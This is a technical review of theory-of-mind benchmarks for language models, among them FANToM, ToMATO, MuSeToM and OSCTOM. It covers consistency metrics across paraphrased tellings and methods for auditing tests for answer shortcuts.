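Kim and colleagues built FANToM from 256 conversations because speakers rarely give away what a character doesn't know, while narrators often do. In one conversation, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. Kailey then comes back, and the model is asked what breed she would think the dog is.

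The correct answer is that Kailey does not know the breed. She has no false belief about it, so strictly this tests whether a model recognises ignorance. The wrong option, that she believes Linda has a golden retriever, repeats words from the part she missed. Some models that did better than others on the factual question did worse at saying what the absent person believed.

Within each set of FANToM questions, only the form of the question varies. With the free-form belief question excluded, people got 87.5% of the sets entirely right, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 26.6% with step-by-step reasoning, and a Flan-T5 XL model trained on FANToM got 53.7%. FANToM has no matching narrated versions of its conversations, so these low scores don't show that conversation is harder than narration.

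In *ToMATO* (2025), Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues created unequal knowledge by hiding characters' thoughts from each other rather than having one leave the room. Two copies of Llama 3 70B played characters in a conversation, each with a personality and a goal that the other could not see. Before each remark, the speaker wrote a private thought starting with a set phrase such as "I feel" or "I think that she feels". A program removed the thought before passing on the remark. If Alice writes that she feels frustrated and Bob writes that she feels relieved, Bob has a false belief about her feelings.

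A character's private thoughts serve as the correct answers, and the wrong options are thoughts the same character had at other points, so all the options have a similar style. As a result, only 1.2% of the words in the options were significantly more common in either right or wrong answers, compared with 4.5% in FANToM. Hiding information also produced more false beliefs, which human judges found in 51% of sampled cases when the goals, personalities and thoughts were private, and in 30.5% when none of them were.

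Overall, people scored 87.3%, Llama 3.1 70B 77.9% and GPT-4o mini 73.5%. Questions about false beliefs were often harder. On questions about what one character thinks the other intends, GPT-4o mini scored 64.9%, but only 47.4% when that belief was false. People's scores also fell, from 93.8% to 78.1%. Some of these answers may be hard to infer from the conversation because the answer key comes from an unspoken thought. The researchers kept only questions that both human reviewers and GPT-4o mini judged valid, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

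ToMATO also repeats each scenario with five pairs of personalities. The characters say and think different things in each version, so these are new conversations rather than retellings of the same events. GPT-4o mini scored slightly higher on questions about conscientious characters than on questions about unconscientious ones (78.7% versus 75.5%).

### Evidence from other senses

In most false-belief stories, characters learn about a change by seeing it or being told. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) adapts 220 stories from BigToM and OpenToM by adding 2,415 written cues. The cues describe what a character sees, hears, touches, smells or tastes, or how she senses her body's position and movement.

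One of the stories is about Noor, the barista who believes that her pitcher contains oat milk. She should conclude that the milk is almond if she tastes the foam and finds it almond-like, but not if she only notices a carton of almond milk nearby. The story and her initial belief stay the same, but the correct answer depends on how strong the cue is, so MuSeToM does more than retell the same events. It tests whether a model can tell when perceiving something is enough to change a belief, whereas the simple update rule assumes that it is.

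MiniMax-M2.5 was the best of 18 models at judging whether the belief should change, scoring 86%, compared with 94% for three graduate students. But it was 46 percentage points better at accepting strong cues than at rejecting weak ones that were relevant to the belief. For GPT-4o, the gap was 69 points. When a strong and a weak cue shared the same story, belief, event and sense, models judged both correctly only 26.7% of the time.

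On average, models were most accurate on visual cues (75.6%), but they correctly rejected only 48.7% of the weak visual cues, compared with 58.8% of the weak taste cues. The senses had different mixtures of questions, so these figures do not show that models reason better about one sense than another. Some of the answers marked correct are also debatable. A careful barista who saw the almond-milk carton might begin to doubt that she had used oat. Chan and colleagues count only a definite change of belief, so their "no change" answer allows for some doubt.

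### A generator that learns to write hard stories

*OSCTOM* (Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues, 2026) automatically generates both the events and their wording. ExploreToM's generator searches for stories that a model gets wrong, while OSCTOM's uses reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a score for each attempt and adjusts its choices to raise that score. OSCTOM's generator builds stories from 15 actions, including lying about a location, watching through a one-way mirror and planting a false memory.

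Small language models, trained on ratings by Llama 3.3 70B, score the stories. The largest share of the score, 40%, rewards what the researchers call observer-self conflict, in which a character's own knowledge contradicts the belief she attributes to someone else. In the workshop story, for example, Lucy knows that the torch is in the locker but thinks that Ivan believes it is in the toolbox.

Srishty and colleagues use a program to track the characters' beliefs and produce the correct answers, and Llama 3.3 70B to turn the list of actions into prose. The answers are reliable only if the prose preserves every detail that affects a belief. A similar rewrite made the answer key for ExploreToM's stories less reliable. Srishty and colleagues recommend stronger audits, especially of the hardest stories.

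They used their 15,000 stories to train a model based on Llama 3.1 8B rather than test one. It scored 76% on FANToM, which they compare with 0.2% for ExploreToM's model. This comparison is misleading because their own table lists 66% for Llama 3.1 8B without the training, so the gain was closer to 10 points. The 0.2% may also come from FANToM's strict scoring of whole question sets, on which Llama 2 70B scored 0.4%. On Hi-ToM, the trained model did slightly worse than the original Llama 3.1 8B (65.3% against 67.8%).

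### Belief and reality inside the model

All these methods evaluate a model by its answers. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) also examines the model's internal state, using very short stories designed to rule out two shortcuts.

In one type of story, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red, but Carol sees only Anna. Carol should think the cup is blue. The researchers randomised the order of the two painters, so repeating the last colour mentioned gives the right answer only when Anna paints last. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 87% overall, but its accuracy differed by 28 points between the two orders. Three models with about 7 billion parameters did well in either order.

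Naming two colours also prevents a model from passing by copying the only colour in the story. On second-order questions, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 94% when the story named one colour and 28% when it named two.

The researchers then used stories that state both a belief and the truth, such as that Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red. They copied small parts of a model's internal state from one story to another and checked how the answer changed. They found two parts with different functions:

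- **The value slot** holds the colour. Copying it from a "red" story into a "blue" one changes the answer to red. A slot identified using belief questions had nearly the same effect on questions about reality, so it does not control whether the model reports a belief or a fact.
- **The router** acts when the model reaches the question, and selects between the believed colour and the real one. The researchers copied a belief router from a story about another object in another colour. The answer switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, and never to the colour in the other story.

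Removing the belief router from OLMo 2 7B cut its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model normally uses the router and that the result is not a by-product of the copying.

The researchers also tested different wordings, but only in Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct. A router identified using "believes" worked with "reckons" and "is convinced" too, so it was not simply detecting one verb.

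The internal experiments covered models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and a few sentence patterns. The stories also state outright what Anna believes or whom Carol saw. The study therefore shows how these models keep a belief separate from a fact, but not whether they can infer from a longer story that Ivan missed something because he was buying lunch. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the internal states count as beliefs.

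### What new wording leaves in place

All four versions of the workshop story name the correct place first, so a model that always names the first place would get every one right. Paraphrasing removes cues in the words but not in the order of events. Each telling therefore needs its own true-belief control, and some should mention the places in a different order. The dialogue could begin with Ivan saying, "The locker was full, so I've put the torch back in the toolbox."

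Language models can also introduce cues when they write the stories. Llama 3 70B wrote ToMATO's conversations, and Shinoda and colleagues warn that this makes comparisons between Llama models and others unfair. Chan and colleagues used several model families to write their cues and had people check them, but a simple classifier could still beat chance using only a cue's wording. Using several writers, including people, makes it less likely that one writer's habits will appear throughout the test.

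Rewriting a story usually also makes it longer. In FANToM, models did worse when they received the whole conversation instead of the relevant part, although the characters had missed the same information in both cases. On StorySim's 100-event stories, DeepSeek R1's most common failure was running out of space while reasoning. To separate such failures from mistakes about beliefs, evaluators can keep the versions similar in length and ask the memory and reality questions about each one.

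### Reporting consistency as well as accuracy

Results on ordinary benchmarks show why testing a single wording is not enough. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found that Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B were less accurate on paraphrased science questions than on the originals. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave the same answer to every paraphrase for an average of only 70% to 85% of questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) cites a study in which trivial formatting changes changed accuracy by up to 76 points. It also warns that average scores can hide instability on individual questions.

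A report on false-belief stories should give the mean accuracy across tellings, the spread between the best and worst telling, and the share of event sequences that the model got right in every telling. Suppose two models each answer questions about ten event sequences, with four tellings of each. Model A gets eight sequences right in every telling and the other two wrong in every telling. Model B gets two sequences right in every telling and each of the other eight wrong in just one telling, with two errors in each telling. Both models have a mean accuracy of 80% and no spread between tellings, but Model A gets 80% of the sequences right in every telling and Model B only 20%.

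| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare template | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Paraphrase | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Dialogue | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Unfamiliar setting | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Mean | 80% | 80% |
| Spread (best minus worst) | 0 points | 0 points |
| Sequences right in every telling | 80% | 20% |

The mean and spread are identical, but Model B's answers depend on the telling for most of the sequences. If all eight of its mistakes were in the dialogues, it would still average 80% and get 20% of the sequences fully correct, but the spread would be 80 points. That would point to a specific problem with dialogue.

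With n tellings and mean accuracy m, the share of sequences right in every telling must lie within these limits:

1 − n(1 − m) ≤ share ≤ m

If the lower limit is negative, it becomes zero. For four tellings and a mean of 80%, the range is 20% to 80%, so Models A and B are at the two extremes. If mistakes were independent, the expected share would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The share tends to fall as the number of tellings grows, so reports should state that number.

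A model that always gives the same wrong answer is consistent, so evaluations should also count correct answers. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, some of the most consistent models had low accuracy.

For tests with a published wording, *Position* (2025) proposes another measure, the model's score on the original minus its average score on the rewordings. A large positive difference could mean that the model has memorised the original, that the rewordings are harder, or that some of them have changed the correct answer, as "approached" does in ParaphrasedToMi.

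Four tellings of the same sequence are not independent evidence, so a confidence interval for Models A and B should be based on ten sequences rather than 40 separate answers.

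## Auditing a finished test for shortcuts

Counterbalancing and rewording remove only the cues the designer has thought of. Others can remain in the finished test, and human reviewers rarely notice them because people answer by following the story. An audit measures how many questions a method can get right without tracking beliefs.

Two published audits looked for shortcuts in different ways. Zhong and colleagues, in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, had a language model propose simple rules and then ran those rules as programs. Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, trained small, old language models on the tests. Both audits covered FANToM, a set of conversations that one person leaves for a while, and they reached opposite conclusions about it.

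### Proposing rules and running them

The rule-based audit by Zhong and colleagues has five steps:

1. Take a small sample of questions with their correct answers, spread evenly over question types, orders of belief and possible answers.
2. Show the sample to a language model and ask it for rules that might produce the answers, such as "name the last container mentioned" or "choose the longer option".
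3. Write each rule as a short program that learns nothing.
4. Run the program on questions that were not in the sample.
5. Compare its accuracy with a baseline.

For a rule h and n held-out questions x with correct answers y, the accuracy is:

A(h) = (1/n) × (number of questions where h(x) = y)

The baseline is whichever is higher, random guessing among K options or always giving the most common answer:

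A₀ = max(1/K, share of the most common answer)

The audit flags the rule if A(h) − A₀ is at least 0.2 and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Zhong and colleagues run the whole procedure three times to catch rules that the first round missed.

Suppose a test asks 40 yes-or-no questions of the form "Does Ben know where the jam is?", and the correct answer is "no" for 24 of them. Random guessing scores 50% on average, but the baseline is 60%, the score from always answering "no". A rule that answers "no" whenever the story contains the words "goes out" gets 34 questions right, or 85%.

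A(h) − A₀ = 34/40 − 0.6 = 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25

A method with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly would get 34 or more of the 40 right less than once in a thousand attempts, so the audit flags the rule. A second rule gets 31 right, or 77.5%. The audit doesn't flag it because it beats the 60% baseline by only 17.5 points, although it beats guessing by 27.5.

If an audit uses the most common answer as its baseline, it will pass any test in which one answer is correct for more than 80% of the questions, because no rule can beat that baseline by 0.2. SimpleToM's awareness questions, where "no" is always correct, are an extreme case. An auditor therefore needs to report the baseline too, and treat a high one as a fault in itself.

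### Measuring what the options give away

The second half of the audit looks for links between an option's surface features and whether it is correct. The features include its length and how many words it shares with the story. For each feature Z, Zhong and colleagues calculate its mutual information with correctness Y, which measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) × log [p(z, y) / (p(z) × p(y))]

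They divide the result by the entropy of Y, the total uncertainty about which options are correct. This gives a score from 0, for a feature unrelated to correctness, to 1, for one that completely determines it. They then average the scores over all features and flag the test if the average is at least 0.15.

Consider 50 questions with two options each. The correct option is the longer one in 40 of them.

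| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Longer option | 40 | 10 |
| Shorter option | 10 | 40 |

If length had no link to correctness, each cell would hold 25 of the 100 options, a probability of 0.25. With logarithms to base 2, the mutual information is:

2 × 0.4 × log(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28

Half the options are correct, so the entropy of Y is exactly 1 and the score for length stays at 0.28. Suppose the option that shares more words with the story is correct in 30 of the 50 questions. By the same calculation, word overlap scores 0.03. The two scores average just over 0.15, so the audit flags the test.

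Suppose the audit also includes a third feature, whether the option comes first or second, which the designer has balanced perfectly. This feature scores 0, so the average drops to 0.10 and the test passes. But the options haven't changed, and anyone who always picks the longer one still gets 80%. Averaging can hide a strong cue among weak ones, so the score for each feature is more useful than the overall figure.

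### Verdicts on eight tests

Zhong and colleagues audited eight tests and flagged ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM. These are the main rules they found:

| Test | Rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | Name the only or most prominent room, or the last container; for questions about the beginning, name the first container | 91% overall |
| FANToM | Answer "yes" if the person's name appears in the excerpt; reject any option containing "does not provide" | 86% of the questions they cover |
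| ToMi | Name the last container for "really" or "now", and the first for "beginning" | 75% overall |
| Hi-ToM | Name the object's location when the outermost character left | 95% overall |

OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM passed. These tests include more questions about what characters want, intend or feel, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that such questions are less prone to shortcuts than questions that only require tracking. That may be right, but rules about containers are also easier to write than rules about intentions, so a language model asked for simple rules might miss a cue in the intention questions for that reason alone. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the method finds about 80% of simple shortcuts and acknowledge that some may remain.

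A flag means that a shortcut works on the test, but it does not show that any particular model used it. On all four flagged tests, the rules scored more than 10 percentage points above GPT-4o, so GPT-4o cannot have been following them consistently. Zhong and colleagues accept these tests for evaluation and object mainly to using them for training. In practice, the two uses are hard to keep separate, because a developer may train a model on one of these tests, or on stories from the same generator, before someone else uses the test to evaluate that model.

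### What training on flagged data did

To measure the harm, Zhong and colleagues trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 on ExploreToM, then tested them on ExploreToM and Hi-ToM. They compared three training methods. Supervised training teaches the model to produce the correct answer directly. The other two use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, and differ in whether the model writes out its reasoning first.

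| Training on ExploreToM | 3B, ExploreToM | 3B, Hi-ToM | 7B, ExploreToM | 7B, Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 38.5% | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Supervised | 96.4% | 32.5% | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement, with reasoning | 93.2% | 31.3% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement, answer only | 95.8% | 32.0% | 96.1% | 34.0% |

Every training method raised ExploreToM scores above 93% but lowered Hi-ToM scores. After training, the larger model no longer outperformed the smaller one on ExploreToM, as one would expect if both had learned a rule simple enough for the smaller model. Language models rated the logical consistency of the written reasoning 4.5 out of 10 before training and 1.0 after.

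The ranking of the methods also changed. On OpenToM, which passed the audit, the 7B model scored 89.1% after reinforcement learning with reasoning, 83.1% after supervised training and 78.7% after reinforcement learning without reasoning. On ExploreToM the order was reversed. The full reversal is weak evidence, because the three ExploreToM scores are within two points and the 3B model's order was slightly different. But at both sizes, reinforcement learning with reasoning came first on OpenToM and last on ExploreToM. A developer who compared the methods only on ExploreToM would probably have dropped the one that worked best on OpenToM.

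Sclar and colleagues, who built ExploreToM, got nearly the opposite result on Hi-ToM. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 79,700 ExploreToM examples, and its score rose from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, from 68% to 95% on ToMi, and from 75% to 81% on BigToM. So training on ExploreToM data does not always lower scores on other tests.

The mix of stories may explain part of the difference. Sclar and colleagues trained five more models, varying the share of stories with at least one question that required belief tracking, and found that a high share was crucial for doing well on ToMi. A model trained mostly on stories in which every character knows where the object is can learn to name the last container. The two studies also used different base models and training settings, and no experiment has separated these factors.

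Neither study's Hi-ToM result is easy to interpret, because Hi-ToM and ToMi are on the flagged list. A gain on them could come partly from rules that work on both tests, and a loss could come from a rule that works only on ExploreToM. Gains on tests without known shortcuts are better evidence of reasoning. Sclar and colleagues' model also improved on OpenToM, but only from 0.39 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) likewise trained small models by reinforcement learning and compared their scores on familiar and unfamiliar tests. They concluded that the models did not acquire a general ability.

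OpenToM passed the audit but may still contain cues. Zhong and colleagues edited its stories slightly to reverse the correct answer, for example by changing "like" to "dislike". The 7B model with supervised training fell from 83.1% on the original stories to 66.0% on the edited ones, while the model trained to reason fell from 89.1% to 81.2%. Part of both drops occurred because some edits left the answer ambiguous. The supervised model's larger drop suggests that it had learned patterns in OpenToM that the audit missed.

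### Training small models on the test

Soubki and Rambow look for shortcuts without having to identify them first. They train a small model on part of a test and see how well it does on the rest. If a model too weak for much reasoning gets nearly everything right, the questions probably contain a pattern it could learn.

A survey of 16 studies found that almost all had checked their tests for problems that people would notice, but fewer than half had checked for patterns that only a machine might exploit, which the survey calls "machine validation". Five of the 16 had found that a model outperformed people on at least one measure, and none of those five had done machine validation.

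This is suggestive, but four of the studies had no human scores, so Soubki and Rambow guessed whether models had outperformed people. They counted one of the four, SimpleToM, as a superhuman result because Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 89.5% when its prompt included extra guidance. Gu and colleagues report that the same model averaged 63.3% without it. The survey also cannot show that missing checks made the tests easy, since researchers who worry about shortcuts probably write harder questions from the start.

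The experiment is stronger evidence. Soubki and Rambow trained BERT, GPT-2 and Flan-T5-base (110 to 248 million parameters) on four tests. They split the questions in three of the tests into five parts, trained on four parts and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The fourth test, Common-ToM, draws its questions from real conversations and already had separate training and test questions. The table shows the average for the three models. Guessing would give 50% on every test.

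| Test | Questions | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | Is the character aware? | 100% |
| SimpleToM | Was the action reasonable? | 100% |
| SimpleToM | What will the character do? | 96.6% |
| BigToM | Story does not state the initial belief | 96.7% |
| BigToM | Story states the initial belief | 92.8% |
| FANToM | Yes or no | 65.8% |
| Common-ToM | All | 61.3% |
| FANToM | Two options | 49.3% |

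### Why a high score is a warning

The perfect scores on SimpleToM arise because every character is unaware, so the correct answers to the awareness and judgement questions never change. A small model only needs to learn one constant answer for each.

GPT-5, tested without such training, got most of the judgement questions wrong. It evidently did not use the pattern that BERT had learned, and it had no way to learn that the answer never changed. The small models' 100% scores show that a model trained on SimpleToM could score perfectly without understanding the characters, but they do not explain the score of a model that was not trained on it.

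A small model can also do well because the question is easy. In BigToM, a sentence states whether the character notices the change, and a model that learns to match that sentence to the right option is using relevant information. If small models succeed this way, BigToM is an easy test of belief tracking, which is a different fault from containing an accidental cue.

An auditor should also keep all the versions of a story together when dividing the questions into training and test parts. BigToM has 25 items for each template, and if these are split between the two parts, a small model can learn about a particular story before answering questions on it. Soubki and Rambow kept each SimpleToM scenario entirely in one part.

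### Why a low score does not clear a test

The small models did no better than guessing on FANToM's two-option questions, but these questions contain a pattern that a larger model can learn. Kim and colleagues, who built FANToM, had trained Flan-T5-XL, a much larger relative of Flan-T5-base, and it scored 93.4% on these questions for conversation topics it had not seen. The correct option is always the one that fits what the absent person heard, and Flan-T5-XL could have learned to recognize it from its wording or from the conversation.

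Soubki and Rambow limited the input to 512 tokens (words and word fragments), which may have been too low a limit. Going by the averages that Kim and colleagues report, the relevant excerpt of a FANToM conversation is about 300 words long and the full conversation about 540. Sclar and colleagues report that some items exceed 1,000 tokens. If a long conversation came first and the input was cut off at the limit, the model might never have received the question or the options.

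A small model can also miss a shortcut because it lacks a skill the shortcut requires, such as comparing two names that are far apart in the text. A low score is therefore informative only if the same model, with the same settings, can find a shortcut of similar difficulty that the auditor has planted.

### Two verdicts on FANToM

The rule-based audit flags FANToM, but the small models do not. Both findings can be correct because the two checks involve different questions and different information.

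| | Rule-based audit | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| Two-option questions | Rejecting "does not provide" is right every time on questions about facts | 49.3% on questions about beliefs |
| Yes-or-no questions | Answering "yes" if the name is in the excerpt is right 85% of the time | 65.8% |

The perfect rule applies to factual questions, such as the breed of Linda's dog, so it shows a flaw in FANToM's reading check. It is not evidence about the belief questions that the small models failed.

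The yes-or-no results are harder to reconcile, because a trained model might be expected to find a rule that is right 85% of the time. But the rule searches for the name only in the excerpt around the person's absence, and a model given the full conversation cannot locate the start of that excerpt. The rule may also beat the baseline by only 10 points, half of what the audit requires. In the example Kim and colleagues print, three of the four people know the answer, and if that is typical, always saying "yes" would score about 75%.

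A single verdict is therefore too coarse for a test with six or more kinds of question. Auditors should report results for each kind separately, and the belief questions matter most.

### When the rule is part of the right answer

A more basic objection is that it seems odd to count ToMi's rule for "really" questions as cheating. When a question asks where the apple really is, the rule is to answer with the last container in the story, which is always right. A careful reader would give the same answer for nearly the same reason, because the apple is wherever people last put it.

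Researchers disagree about what makes a pattern illegitimate, and Eisenstein describes two views in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022). The first view is that no single feature of the input should predict the answer, because a test that allows this is too easy. The second view is that a link between a feature and the answer is spurious only if the feature does not cause the answer. The rule for "really" is a flaw on the first view but not on the second.

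Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to sort such cases. They define two probabilities for a feature and an answer:

- **Probability of necessity:** in an example that has the feature and the answer, how likely the answer is to change if the feature changes.
- **Probability of sufficiency:** in an example that has neither, how likely the answer is to appear if someone adds the feature.

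A director's name in a film review scores low on both, because replacing "Spielberg" with another name does not make the review more or less favourable. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, since its effect depends on the rest of the sentence. A good model should ignore the director's name but has to use "not". The same test sorts the features of the story about Ben and his jam, in which the correct answer is the fridge:

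| Feature | If it changes, does the answer change? | Is it enough to produce the answer? | How a model should treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character is called Ben | No | No | Ignore it |
| The correct option is the longer one | No | No | Ignore it |
| Ben is out when Clara moves the jam | Usually | No, because someone may tell him | Use it along with everything else he learns |

The first two are plain shortcuts if they predict the answer. A model that relied on the third alone would be using too little of the story, which is a different mistake. Removing every link between absence and false belief would make the test unrealistic, so it is better to add a few stories in which Ben hears about the move.

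By this standard, ToMi's rule is sound for the "really" question as long as the last container mentioned is where the object ended up. It fails when a story ends with Clara wiping an empty jar, so adding a few such endings would show whether a model tracks the object or picks the last container mentioned. The rule Zhong and colleagues report for Hi-ToM is also nearly correct for stories in which characters leave one by one, so a high score for it is weaker evidence of a flaw than it seems.

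Counterexamples written to expose a shortcut can also be harder for other reasons. Joshi and colleagues tested one model, RoBERTa-large, on whether one sentence follows from another, using pairs that share most of their words but in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. The model got 93.6% right on such pairs from an ordinary test set and 56.2% on pairs from a set written to expose reliance on shared words. The second set also required more knowledge of grammar, such as the passive voice, so the lower score does not measure that reliance alone. New false-belief stories that test for a cue should therefore change as little as possible besides that cue.

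### Hiding part of the question

An auditor can also check for shortcuts without a list of rules, by removing information needed to track beliefs and seeing whether scores stay high. The figures below assume two answer options, each correct half the time.

| What the model receives | Expected score | What a higher score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options, without the story | 50% | The wording gives away the answer |
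| Story and options, without the question | 50%, if each story has a belief question and a reality question with opposite answers | One option stands out regardless of what the question asks |
| Options only | 50% | Correct and wrong options differ in style |
| Everything except the sentence that says whether the character saw the move | 50% | Something else in the story gives away what the character knows |

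The last check suits tests with matched pairs. Removing the sentence that determines whether the character's belief is true or false should leave the false-belief story and its true-belief control identical, so a score above chance means they differ in some unplanned way.

When part of a test question is removed, the prompt should make that clear to the model. *Mind Your Theory* (2024) did this for Hi-ToM by telling the model that it would receive "a question about an unseen story". That study asked only for the order of belief, which the question's wording reveals, but an auditor could use the same opening and ask for the answer instead. The prompt should also require a guess, because a model may reasonably reply that it cannot answer without the story, leaving the auditor with nothing to score.

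Sample size matters when interpreting the results. On 200 two-option questions, guessing will score between about 43% and 57% in 95% of attempts, so a score of 55% is no cause for concern. Training a small model on the cut-down questions is also worthwhile, because it can find shortcuts that a model not trained on them would have no way to detect. For example, BERT would probably learn from SimpleToM's judgement questions alone that "reasonable" is always the correct answer.

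If an audit finds a rule, the test may still be usable, because evaluators can score the questions on which the rule fails separately. Suppose a rule gives the correct answer to 160 of 200 two-option questions, and a model gets 180 right, or 90%. If the model gets 158 of those 160 right but only 22 of the other 40, its accuracy where the rule fails is 55%, barely better than guessing. If it had instead got 144 of the 160 and 36 of the 40, it would have scored 90% on both groups, and the rule could not explain its performance.
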